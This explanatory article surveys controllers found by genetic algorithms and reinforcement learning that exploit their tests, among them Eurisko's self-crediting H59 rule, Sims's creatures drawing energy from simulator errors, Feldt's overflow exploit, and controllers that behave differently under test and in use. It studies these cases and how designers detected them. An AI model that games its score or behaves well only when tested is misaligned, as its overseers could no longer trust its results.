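# Controllers evolved or adapted to pass tests, and how they escape their designers' limits

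## What a controller selected by tests is

A controller is the part of a system, in hardware or software, that turns inputs into actions. In a walking robot, it takes in joint angles and foot contacts and sets the force of each motor. Engineers usually design controllers from an understanding of the machine. They can also find them by trial, producing many variants, testing each one, keeping the best and varying those again. Alan Turing proposed such an evolutionary process in the 1950s because he thought machines able to learn would be too difficult for a human to design outright. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) dates the first such experiments on autonomous robots to the early 1990s.

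Selection by tests keeps whichever variants do well when tried, and they often do well by means that nobody planned. Some break a limit that the designers thought they had set. Researchers have seen this in simulated creatures, electronic circuits, automatic program repair and AI agents.

### The terms, on a walking robot

*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter on evolving neural networks, gives the example of a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground. Its controller receives 24 readings, ten from laser distance sensors and the rest from joint angles and ground contacts, but not the robot's position on the map. It outputs a torque for each of the four motors.

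A test is the procedure and conditions designers use to try out a variant. Here the simulator generates a random stretch of terrain, and the walker must cross it within a time limit without falling over. The score, called fitness in evolutionary computing and reward in reinforcement learning, is the number designers use to compare variants. The walker earns points for distance and loses a few for the torque it uses, and a complete crossing is worth about 300. The selection loop is the cycle of producing variants, scoring them, and keeping or copying the best.

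An intended limit is a bound that the designers meant the system to stay within, whether or not anything enforces it. An exploit is a variant that scores well by means the designers did not intend and would reject. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead covered distance by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

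### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s, is the best-known selection loop. It first needs an encoding, a way to write a controller as a string that a program can copy and alter. The walker's controller is a small neural network, a chain of weighted sums, so the list of its weights describes it completely. Some researchers write each weight in bits. *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* uses eight bits for each connection weight in its robot experiments, which allows 256 values between −5 and +5, about 0.04 apart.

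The algorithm starts from a population of random strings, usually between a few dozen and a thousand. The program builds a controller from each string, runs it through the test and records the score. Most of these first walkers fall over at once. Because the terrain differs from run to run, a weak controller can get easy terrain and a good one hard terrain. In the walker example, the program therefore scored each controller by its average over 16 terrains. The final controller averaged more than 300 points over 100 new terrains, which is the standard for calling the task solved. When the program scored controllers on single terrains, the best one reached only 220 to 230.

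Selection comes next. In a common scheme, which Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, work through on a toy problem, the chance that controller *i* becomes a parent is its share of the total score:

Pr(*i*) = score(*i*) / (sum of all scores)

Their five sample controllers scored 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, a total of 61. The best one has a 28% chance of being selected at each draw, so it would average about 1.4 offspring in a new population of five. The worst would average about 0.7, so weak controllers do not vanish at once. Other schemes are harsher. Truncation selection, for instance, keeps only a top fraction of the controllers.

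The program then alters the copies. Crossover combines two parents by cutting both strings at the same random place and swapping the tails, so ABCDEFG and abcdefg, cut after the third letter, become ABCdefg and abcDEFG. This helps only if the encoding groups the pieces that work together. Mutation makes small random changes. The experiments with eight-bit weights began with a 2% chance of flipping each bit, which changes about 15% of the weights in every copy. If the program reads the bits as an ordinary binary number, one flip can move a weight by as little as 0.04 or as much as 5, depending on the bit.

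The new controllers are then tested, and the next generation begins. *Morphological communication*, a study of a simulated robot built of struts and strings, used a modest population of 150 controllers. In each generation, the researchers ranked the controllers by how far the robot's centre of mass travelled, removed the lower half, and replaced it with 75 offspring of the survivors, 30% of them produced by crossover. They repeated this for 1,000 generations.

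A run of this kind tries only a tiny fraction of the possible controllers. A controller that picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* situations can take m^n forms. The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* gives the example of a very small game with 250 situations and four actions, which allows roughly 10^150 controllers. Nobody can inspect that many beforehand and rule out the unwanted ones. Designers influence the result at only a few points, chiefly when they choose the encoding, the test and the score. After that, the program selects which controllers to copy by score alone, and the score does not record how a controller earned its points.

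### Reinforcement learning and online adaptation

Reinforcement learning also improves a controller by trial and reward, but in its usual form it learns during the trial. A genetic algorithm scores the whole controller by one total after the walker has finished. A typical reinforcement learning method keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects it after every step. If it predicts 5 points from one situation and only 2 from the next, with no reward in between, it lowers the 5. Over many trials, credit for a late reward spreads back to the early actions that led to it. In the toy problem of Moriarty and colleagues, an agent moves across a grid and collects the number on each square, and one particular downward step lands it on a square worth −5. The step-by-step method lowers its estimate for that one action. The genetic algorithm gives a lower score to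 every controller that takes the step, even if its other moves are good, and the step dies out because those controllers leave fewer copies. The two families overlap, since Moriarty and colleagues class evolution as one way of solving reinforcement learning problems and many of the systems they survey combine both.

The choice of method does affect how well a given reward function works. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, compared one leading algorithm from each family and found that the reward function strongly influenced both, but in different ways. A reward that suits one may need redesign for the other. On the two-legged walker, PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in their comparison, averages 240 to 250 points, which is more than evolution achieves when it scores controllers on single terrains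 and less than it achieves when it scores them on averages of 16. In this example, how controllers were scored mattered at least as much as the family of algorithm.

Online adaptation takes place after the designers have put the controller to work. A robot with a broken leg, for example, tries a few gaits, measures its speed with each and keeps the fastest. This doesn't require a population or generations, but the robot tests each variant during real use, so a bad one has real consequences. Online adaptation often builds on earlier search. A six-legged robot that recovered from damage in under two minutes drew on a stock of gaits that its designers had evolved in simulation. All three methods select controllers only on measured behaviour. If the walker's score doesn't include joint wear, none of the methods will favour a gait that spares the joints over one that ruins them but scores the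 same.

### Kinds of intended limit

Suppose the walker's designers believe it is subject to five limits. Its feet cannot pass through the ground. It may use only a certain amount of motor energy. It cannot use its left knee, because they have switched off the motor there to study limping. Any controller that jerks its joints dangerously will fail the bench test they run before copying it. Finally, it must "walk upright", a requirement written in the project plan. The designers intend all five limits, but they have very different grounds for expecting each one to hold.

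One assumption in the physical model is that the ground is solid. Real ground stops a robot's foot, but in a simulator collision code has to stop it, and the limit holds only where that code is correct. If the program checks for contact at fixed intervals, a fast foot can be above the floor at one check and below it at the next. Designers seldom write such a limit down. Krakovna and colleagues note that assumptions of this type are usually details that never occurred to the designer.

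An energy budget is a resource cap, and a meter with a cut-off enforces it. But the meter limits only the quantity it measures, which may not be the one the designers cared about. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of cases from researchers, includes programs under a cap on processor time that slept forever and so used none. A cap also differs from a penalty. The textbook walker has no energy cap, only a small deduction for torque, so a controller raises its score whenever it gains more points for distance than it loses for torque.

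The disabled knee's motor physically cannot produce torque because it receives no current. Designers usually also intend that the robot can no longer do what the motor was for, but nothing enforces this. A sharp swing of the hip may still bend the knee well enough. Similarly, an evolved robot arm with a disabled gripper forced its fingers open by striking a box.

The bench test is a screening test, so it enforces the limit only during the test and under the test's conditions. A controller that passes is then copied and used, and its joint movements aren't checked again unless someone has arranged monitoring. If the sensor readings on the bench differ from those elsewhere, a controller can move the joints gently on the bench and violently elsewhere.

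Nothing enforces the rule "walk upright", because it is written in the project plan and is not among the walker's 24 readings. The designers can turn it into a term in the score, such as a deduction for a tilted torso, or into a check that rejects tilted robots. The rule is then only as strong as that term or check. A controller that takes text as input, such as a language model, can receive the rule itself, but this does not guarantee that it will obey.

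### Three outcomes that look alike

A controller that surprises its designers with a high score may have found an unusual but valid solution. Floreano and Keller describe two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive through a looping maze without collisions. The best ones drove at about half their top speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. They stayed at half speed because it suited their sensors, not because the search was stuck. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so when the researchers forced the robots to drive faster, they detected walls too late and often hit them.

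Reward hacking is a different outcome, in which the controller gets a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. The sliding robot is an example. Neither the score nor the strangeness of the behaviour distinguishes reward hacking from a valid solution, so somebody has to compare the behaviour with what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable surprises on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The comparison can be hard in the middle of the spectrum, but it is much easier where the designers named a limit in advance, because whether the dead knee bent is a question of fact. An exploit can also break a limit without being reward hacking, as when a walker does the full task of crossing every terrain but uses the knee it was supposed to do without.

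A controller may also behave differently under test and in use. A walker can cross the test terrain with a gait its designers like, then fall over on the first real slope. A fixed controller computes the same function everywhere, so, apart from chance, the cause must be some difference between the conditions. Selection may have favoured a controller that did well by luck on an easy map. The simulator may have got friction wrong, which is one source of what roboticists call the reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and in the physical world. Or the readings may contain a cue that is present only during the test, and selection may have kept a controller whose good conduct depends on it. A high score on the original test doesn't rule out any of these. The usual precaution is a held-out test, which is used only to check the result and not for selection. *A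 neuroevolution-driven agent-based model of coral larvae settlement*, for example, evolves controllers for simulated larvae in a training phase, then freezes them and runs them in modified environments. Such a test can catch only the differences that its own conditions bring out.

Researchers often say that an evolved controller "cheated" or "played dumb". These words are shorthand, and the term "exploit" does not imply intention. In a genetic algorithm, mutation is random and selection copies strings with high scores. Neither step contains the designers' limit, so neither can aim to break it. Lehman and colleagues often use such words themselves, but they state that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. A controller that can represent a rule and predict what will happen if it breaks the rule might break it intentionally. Showing that it acted on such a prediction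 would require evidence of how it chose its action, which a high score obtained in a forbidden way does not provide.

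## Controllers evolved in simulation, 1983 to 2018

### Eurisko

One of the earliest recorded exploits occurred in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover new concepts in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. It applied heuristics, which are rules of thumb that propose something to try when certain conditions hold. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program kept a record for each heuristic and concept, including a number called Worth between 0 and 1,000. Worth rose when the heuristic or concept led to useful results and fell when it wasted computing time. Other things being equal, Eurisko ran the heuristics with higher Worth, and it made new heuristics by altering old ones. This was a selection loop with Worth as the score, although it had no separate generations.

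H59, one of the first rules that Eurisko made, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat could not see why at first. After monitoring it, he found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Other rules had produced these conjectures, but Eurisko credited rules according to that list, and any rule could write to it.

The general problem was hard to fix because the program's own rules could change any safeguard Lenat added. He had stored much of the program in a form that the rules could change so that it could improve itself. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rules could not change.

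Eurisko's best-known success also depended on loopholes. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of a space war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet. Eurisko started from about twenty large ships, close to what most entrants brought, and simulated battles between variants. After each battle it tried to turn the differences between winner and loser into new design rules. It arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Some details worked only because of how the game counted damage. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew to keep fighting at full strength after the first hit.

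The fleet won. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat claims about 60% of the credit because he went through the results every morning, deleting the program's bad rules and rewarding its good ones. He also concedes that the program found loopholes in the game but little that would apply to a real navy. The ships were valid solutions for Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but exploits for the organisers, who had wanted the rules to produce plausible fleets.

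### Sims's creatures

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved bodies and controllers together. Each creature was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints, with a network of simple functions that turned sensor readings into joint forces. He typically used 300 creatures per generation, kept the best fifth and let them produce offspring in proportion to their scores. On land, the score was average speed over the ground during about ten simulated seconds.

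Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's first land creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over instead of walking. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Falling earned a good score because the test measured the average horizontal speed of the centre of mass. When a rigid pole ten metres tall topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves five metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 0.5 metres per second without any joint moving, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims then changed the test so that the simulation first ran without friction or joint forces, and measurement began only after the creature's centre of mass had stopped sinking. For swimmers, he gave more weight to speed late in the trial, so that continued movement scored higher than one initial push.

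Peter Krcah later had similar trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They fell head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air, and scored almost ten times as high as the earlier jumpers. Sims had suggested a slightly different measure, the height of the creature's lowest part. If the program checks which part is lowest at each moment, the somersault scores very little, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high.

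All of these bodies obeyed the simulated physics, and a real pole would also fall over. But Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts, using energy that came from errors in the simulator's arithmetic.

### How a time step adds energy

A simulator calculates motion in short time steps. The simplest procedure, Euler's method, keeps velocity and force at their starting values throughout each step. This works well unless they change a lot within a step, as they do in a part that swings back and forth quickly.

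Take a block of 1 kg on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Somebody pulls it 0.1 m to one side and lets go. The spring holds 0.5 joules, and without friction the total should stay at 0.5 joules forever. Euler's method with a step of 0.1 seconds gives these values:

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Total energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
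| 0.2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −2 | 4 |

In the first step the block gains speed from the spring, but the calculation leaves it where it was, so the spring keeps its energy too. The same kind of error recurs at every step. In general, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (*ω* Δ*t*)²

where Δ*t* is the time step and *ω*, the square root of stiffness divided by mass, measures how fast the part oscillates. Here *ω* is 10 per second, the product is 1, and the energy doubles. After one second it has grown about a thousandfold. With steps of 0.01 seconds it grows 2.7-fold in the same second, which is much less but still wrong.

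The energy gain grows with the square of the oscillation frequency, which also explains the twitching. A part that oscillates ten times more slowly gains only 1% per step of 0.1 seconds, so a programmer watching ordinary swimming may not notice the error. Light parts on stiff joints oscillate fastest and gain the most. A creature that pushes against the water with such a part turns the false energy into speed, which raises its score.

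The published system uses a better method than Euler's, a Runge–Kutta formula that evaluates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step size. For the block above, the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta formula would lose about 1% of the energy in a 0.1-second step, whereas Euler's method doubles it. Sims also had to fix other bugs. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a collision error and threw them into the air. He warns in the paper that any energy leak, even from rounding, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

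### Feldt's aircraft brake

Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden evolved programs to control a brake that stops landing aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes it as a runway system, while Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums every 10 metres. The computer's basic readings are how much cable has run out and how fast the drums are turning.

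The aircraft weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, with up to 88 million joules of energy. The program has to stop them within 335 metres without loading the cable with more than 360 kilonewtons, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 *g* or pulling on the hook harder than the aircraft's structure allows. These limits conflict because the program is not given the aircraft's mass. Stopping the heaviest aircraft at full energy in 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, which would slow the lightest one at 6.7 *g*. A good program has to work out the mass from how the drums slow down and adjust the pressure before the cable runs out.

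In Feldt's 1998 experiment, each program braked 25 simulated aircraft. The system added up penalties for overrunning the cable and for excessive cable force, hook force and deceleration, so a perfect program scored zero. The penalty was larger for an aircraft that overran at speed than for one that stopped just too late, so that selection could favour programs that had at least begun to brake.

Feldt had expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, when he first tried it in 1997, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. A computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits, and in some formats a number that is too large starts again from zero, as when a 16-bit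 counter passes 65,535. If a program braked hard enough, the force in the simulator overflowed and sometimes came out as zero. The program was then scored as if it had put no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot, when in reality it would have applied an enormous force to all three.

The published explanation leaves two gaps. First, a zero force removes three of the four penalties, but an aircraft with no braking force will overrun the cable and incur the fourth. The simulated aircraft must still have stopped, perhaps because the overflow affected only some moments of the landing or only the values used for scoring. Second, Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but in standard floating-point arithmetic an overflow gives infinity, and a return to zero is typical of integers. It is therefore unclear which calculation failed.

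Feldt's 1998 experiment gives reason to doubt the early success. Feldt ran evolution 80 times, with 1,000 programs over 200 generations each time, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these 80 programs failed on 392 landings, and the average program failed on 13%. Light, fast aircraft were among the hardest cases. The programs usually braked them too sharply, and Feldt suggests this was probably because the programs made poor use of the aircraft's mass.

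These 10,000 landings were a held-out test in that most of the masses and speeds were new to the programs. But the test used the same simulator that had selected the programs, so it could not have exposed an overflow, because the faulty calculation would have given the same zero again.

Feldt wanted to achieve fault tolerance by evolving several programs for the same task that fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote among them hides the failure of any one. The ten best programs mostly failed on the same inputs, but voting still helped a little. In 41 of the 120 possible groups of three, the vote failed less often than the group's best member, and the largest improvement was from 559 failures to 444. Voting does not protect against a flaw in the simulator, because selection has fitted all the programs to that same simulator. Feldt calls the evaluation environment a single point of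 failure and writes that it is crucial to keep it free of errors. In his later thesis, he concedes that the method showed little potential for real fault-tolerant software. He found it more useful for exploring a problem, for instance to see which inputs are difficult and how requirements trade off.

### Vibrating robots and agents that climbed walls

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small elastic cells. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator saved computing time with a rule of thumb that gave bodies with fewer cells longer time steps. Selection produced robots with only a few cells, and the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this with an upward push, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor.

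The push added energy that no work had supplied, for much the same reason as in the block example. Many simulators treat the ground as a stiff spring, which stores energy in proportion to the square of the depth to which it is pressed. A real foot has to do work to press that far. In a simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds, a foot that falls at 1 metre per second and crosses the surface at the start of a step can be 1 cm deep before the program first applies any force. The spring then pushes the foot out as though the foot had done that work. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the foot would be 1 mm deep and gain a hundredth of the energy.

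Cheney's group raised the minimum body size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The original time-step rule was a reasonable way to save computing time for bodies that an engineer had designed, but it made the accuracy of the test depend on body size, which the evolutionary search could change.

By the 2000s researchers could use ready-made physics and game engines. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a new version of Sims's system on ordinary PCs. A ready-made engine saves work, but users who did not write its code may not know its faults. In the video game NERO, released in 2005 and built on the Torque engine, players train a team of robots by setting up exercises, and the robots evolve while the game runs. Players often placed walls around the robots so that they would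 learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in Torque and carried them straight up the vertical walls. The developers fixed the bug, and the robots then evolved to walk around the walls.

### The reality gap and minimal simulations

None of the physical exploits above would work on a real machine. But a controller can fail there even if the simulator has no bugs. Real motors of the same model differ, wheels slip, batteries run down and sensor readings vary slightly from moment to moment. Selection tunes a controller to the test conditions, so if simulated friction is always exactly 0.5, selection doesn't penalise a gait that works only at that value.

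Nick Jakobi worked on this problem at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, evolved controllers in simulation for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and then ran them on the real robot. They compared simulations with no noise, with about as much random noise as they had measured on the robot, and with twice that amount. Behaviour carried over best with the realistic amount. Doubling the noise worked less well because a controller can also come to depend on noise that the real robot does not have.

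Jakobi then developed what he called minimal simulations, in which the designer carefully models only the features of the world that the behaviour needs. Everything else can be crude, but it must vary at random between trials. A controller that relies on a crude feature then does well in some trials and badly in others, which lowers its average score. The carefully modelled features also vary slightly, so that controllers tolerate small errors in them. Jakobi used the method for a Khepera in a maze and an eight-legged walking robot, among others.

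Suppose the friction in each trial is a random value between 0.3 and 0.8. A fast gait that works only between 0.50 and 0.52 succeeds in 4% of trials, while a slower gait that works anywhere above 0.4 succeeds in 80%. Selection would favor the fast gait if friction were fixed at 0.51.

Randomness protects against dependence on a feature of the simulation only if the designer thought to vary it. If feet sink into the simulated floor in the same way in every trial, for example, random friction will not stop a robot from exploiting that.

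### Domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning researchers took up a very similar idea in the 2010s under the name domain randomisation. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. Most of the images looked nothing like a real room. Given images from a real camera, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot arm to pick them up.

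OpenAI extended this in 2019 to a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. The training program automatically widened the range of simulated friction, sizes, masses and other properties as the controller improved. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the learned controller handled the cube. The controller also worked on the real hand, which completed about 60% of attempts that needed 15 face turns but only about 20% of those that needed 26.

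By 2025 training in simulation was a common way to make legged and humanoid robots walk, but faster movements were still difficult. He, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation to imitate athletic movements such as jumps and kicks. They ran the controllers on the real robot, recorded how its motion differed from the simulation, and trained a second network to correct the simulator. Further training in the corrected simulator brought the real robot's movements closer to the intended ones. Motors overheated and hardware failed during the recordings, which limited the data, so the team corrected only the ankle joints for the real robot. Controllers trained in simulation now work well on real robots for many movements, but the most demanding movements can still require data from the real robot, which has to perform them before a good controller exists.

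### Whether better simulators remove the problem

Better simulators remove particular exploits. Fixes to the simulators stopped Sims's swimmers from gaining free energy and the NERO robots from climbing walls. Researchers could eliminate the problem this way if it came only from a fixed list of bugs.

Lehman and colleagues report a case which suggests that the list of flaws to correct can be long. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an established model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model had been good enough for the arrangements physicists normally study, but the search led to arrangements outside that range.

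A more accurate simulation also takes more computing time, and the search must simulate every variant it tests. Feldt simulated braking in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, during which the fastest aircraft travels more than six metres, and his simulator left out the stretching of the tape. He expected that better control would need smaller steps and therefore more computing power. Cheney's rule for the time step was a similar compromise between accuracy and computing time. Faster computers make a more accurate simulator practical, but they also let the search test more variants, which gives it more chances to find any remaining fault in the simulator.

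Other exploits do not depend on inaccurate physics. Sims's falling towers would also fall in a perfect simulator, and he got rid of them by changing the test. In 2018, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q*bert that finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to go on to the next level and kept awarding points. The player scored nearly a million points, when the previous best for such programs had been about 24,000. A more faithful copy of Q*bert would have contained the same bug, because the game itself was the task.

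Better simulators therefore help most when the score already measures what the designers want and the remaining errors are in the simulated physics. Even then, designers still have to confirm the result on the real machine. Some researchers avoided simulation and scored each variant on physical hardware, as Adrian Thompson did with circuits on a reconfigurable chip.

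## Circuits evolved on real chips, 1995 to 2006

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that its user can rewire by writing to its memory. It contains a grid of cells, each of which computes a simple logic function, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". The bits in the memory determine which function each cell computes and which neighbours it takes its inputs from. The file of these bits is called the bitstream. A genetic algorithm can use bitstreams as its strings, load each one onto the chip and score the real circuit without a simulator.

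### The rules that make a chip digital

A cell contains a few transistors that amplify so strongly that its output usually ends up close to either 0 or 5 volts. Engineers call these values 0 and 1 and ignore the voltages in between. This works only if no other part of the circuit uses an output while its voltage is still changing. Most designs therefore include a clock, a regular pulse that sets when storage elements take in new values. The pulses are far enough apart for all voltages to settle.

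Designers also avoid uncontrolled feedback, where a cell's output affects its own input without waiting for the clock. Suppose a cell that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 has its output wired straight back to its input. The output then has no stable logic value. If the cell takes 5 nanoseconds to react, it may flip every 5 nanoseconds or settle at a voltage between those for 0 and 1, depending on the transistors and the temperature.

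Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, that if a design follows such rules, the manufacturer guarantees it will behave as its logic predicts over a stated range of conditions, and it will work on other chips too. But an FPGA does not enforce the rules, and its memory accepts a bitstream full of uncontrolled feedback like any other.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, argued that people need these rules because they have to analyse a circuit to design it, whereas a selection loop only has to score it. In 1995 they described a robot that avoided walls using echoes from two sonars. Its controller had only 32 bits of memory and a few one-bit storage elements. The genetic algorithm could set which signals were synchronised to the clock, and the evolved controller used both clocked and unclocked signals.

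### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson then removed the clock altogether. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes his experiment, the first to evolve the configuration of an FPGA directly on the chip. The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output steadily at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or an external timing component, but the circuit had neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times longer.

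The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described the whole circuit. There were about 10^542 possible strings. None could damage the chip, because all its internal connections ran in one direction and two outputs could never drive the same wire, so the genetic algorithm could test any string it produced.

The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones. On average, the best string had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover occurred 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

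To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. During each burst an integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time, recorded the output. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

| *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The score used the absolute value of the difference, so either tone could produce the higher voltage.

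The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1%, but the experiment depended on them. A plain wire from input to output should score zero, because its output is high half the time for both tones. Without the correction, it earned a small positive score because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Selection then settled on circuits that copied the input, and they never improved further. Thompson chose the constants so that such circuits scored zero. He had also tried a score that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, but it failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

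The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit basically copied its input. By generation 650 its output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, but it still copied the 10 kHz tone. Around generation 2,550 the output waveforms would, Thompson says, look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run after 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, so testing 50 circuits in each generation took just over two weeks in total, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

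### The 32 working cells

Thompson wanted to know which of the 100 cells the final circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell, and otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. In the end, he could fix the outputs of all but 32 cells without making the circuit worse.

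Some of these 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

He and Paul Layzell later spent months analysing the circuit. They found that whenever the input goes high, all the feedback loops settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. The circuit then appears to do nothing until the input falls again, 500 microseconds after it rose for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended. Some physical quantity must have kept changing during the pulse while the logic values stayed constant. Thompson and Layzell ruled out several candidates, including hidden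 pulses running around the loops and the chip heating itself. They guessed that a stray capacitance, an unintended store of charge in the chip, was slowly charging or discharging.

After the pulse, one part of the circuit briefly oscillates in a way that depends on the pulse length, and the rest converts this into a steady output. The conversion depends on precise delays between the parts. The unconnected cells all lie on or next to the paths of these signals, and interfering with those cells had much the same effect as changing the delays in a simulation. Neither the simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the timing effect.

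Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a magazine column, objects that a circuit nobody fully understands is hard or even impossible to verify. The analysis partly addresses this objection. Because the loops return to the same logic state every time the input goes high, the circuit is unlikely to run normally for weeks and then drift into erratic behaviour. But nobody could calculate from the analysis how the circuit would behave on a different chip.

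### Heat, other regions and other chips

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over this 10-degree range. It also handled tones that were not used during its evolution, giving a steady high output for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one for anything below 1.6 kHz. He then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. Brief pulses to 0 volts interrupted the high output at 43 °C, and brief pulses to 5 volts interrupted the low one at 23.5 °C. The circuit had no time reference except the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

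Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this population back to the original region, the same thing happened.

The evidence supports the claim that selection had tuned the circuit to one piece of silicon, but it does not show that the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved, as is popularly claimed. Thompson raised that possibility as a question in the original paper and investigated it by testing different regions of one chip. He and Layzell later reported that performance fell on another chip of the same model, but they gave no figure. Gordon and Bentley write that the design was not portable to another chip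 or even to another region. Their description is fair by an engineer's standard, which requires a steady output, although a 7% loss is far from complete failure.

### Oscillators that picked up radio signals

Layzell built a test board with a grid of electronic switches that let a computer connect components in almost any arrangement. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how he used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave with no input. Oscillators usually rely on a capacitor to set their frequency, but capacitors take up a lot of room on a chip. Layzell supplied only ten transistors and aimed for 25 kHz.

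Ten transistors connected at random will almost never oscillate, so in early trials that rewarded only oscillation, selection had nothing to work on. Layzell therefore also rewarded any output signal for its strength, even if it was just noise. The score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. If *f* was 60 Hz or less, the circuit scored only *a*. Layzell set this limit so that circuits would not score points for picking up the hum of UK mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz.

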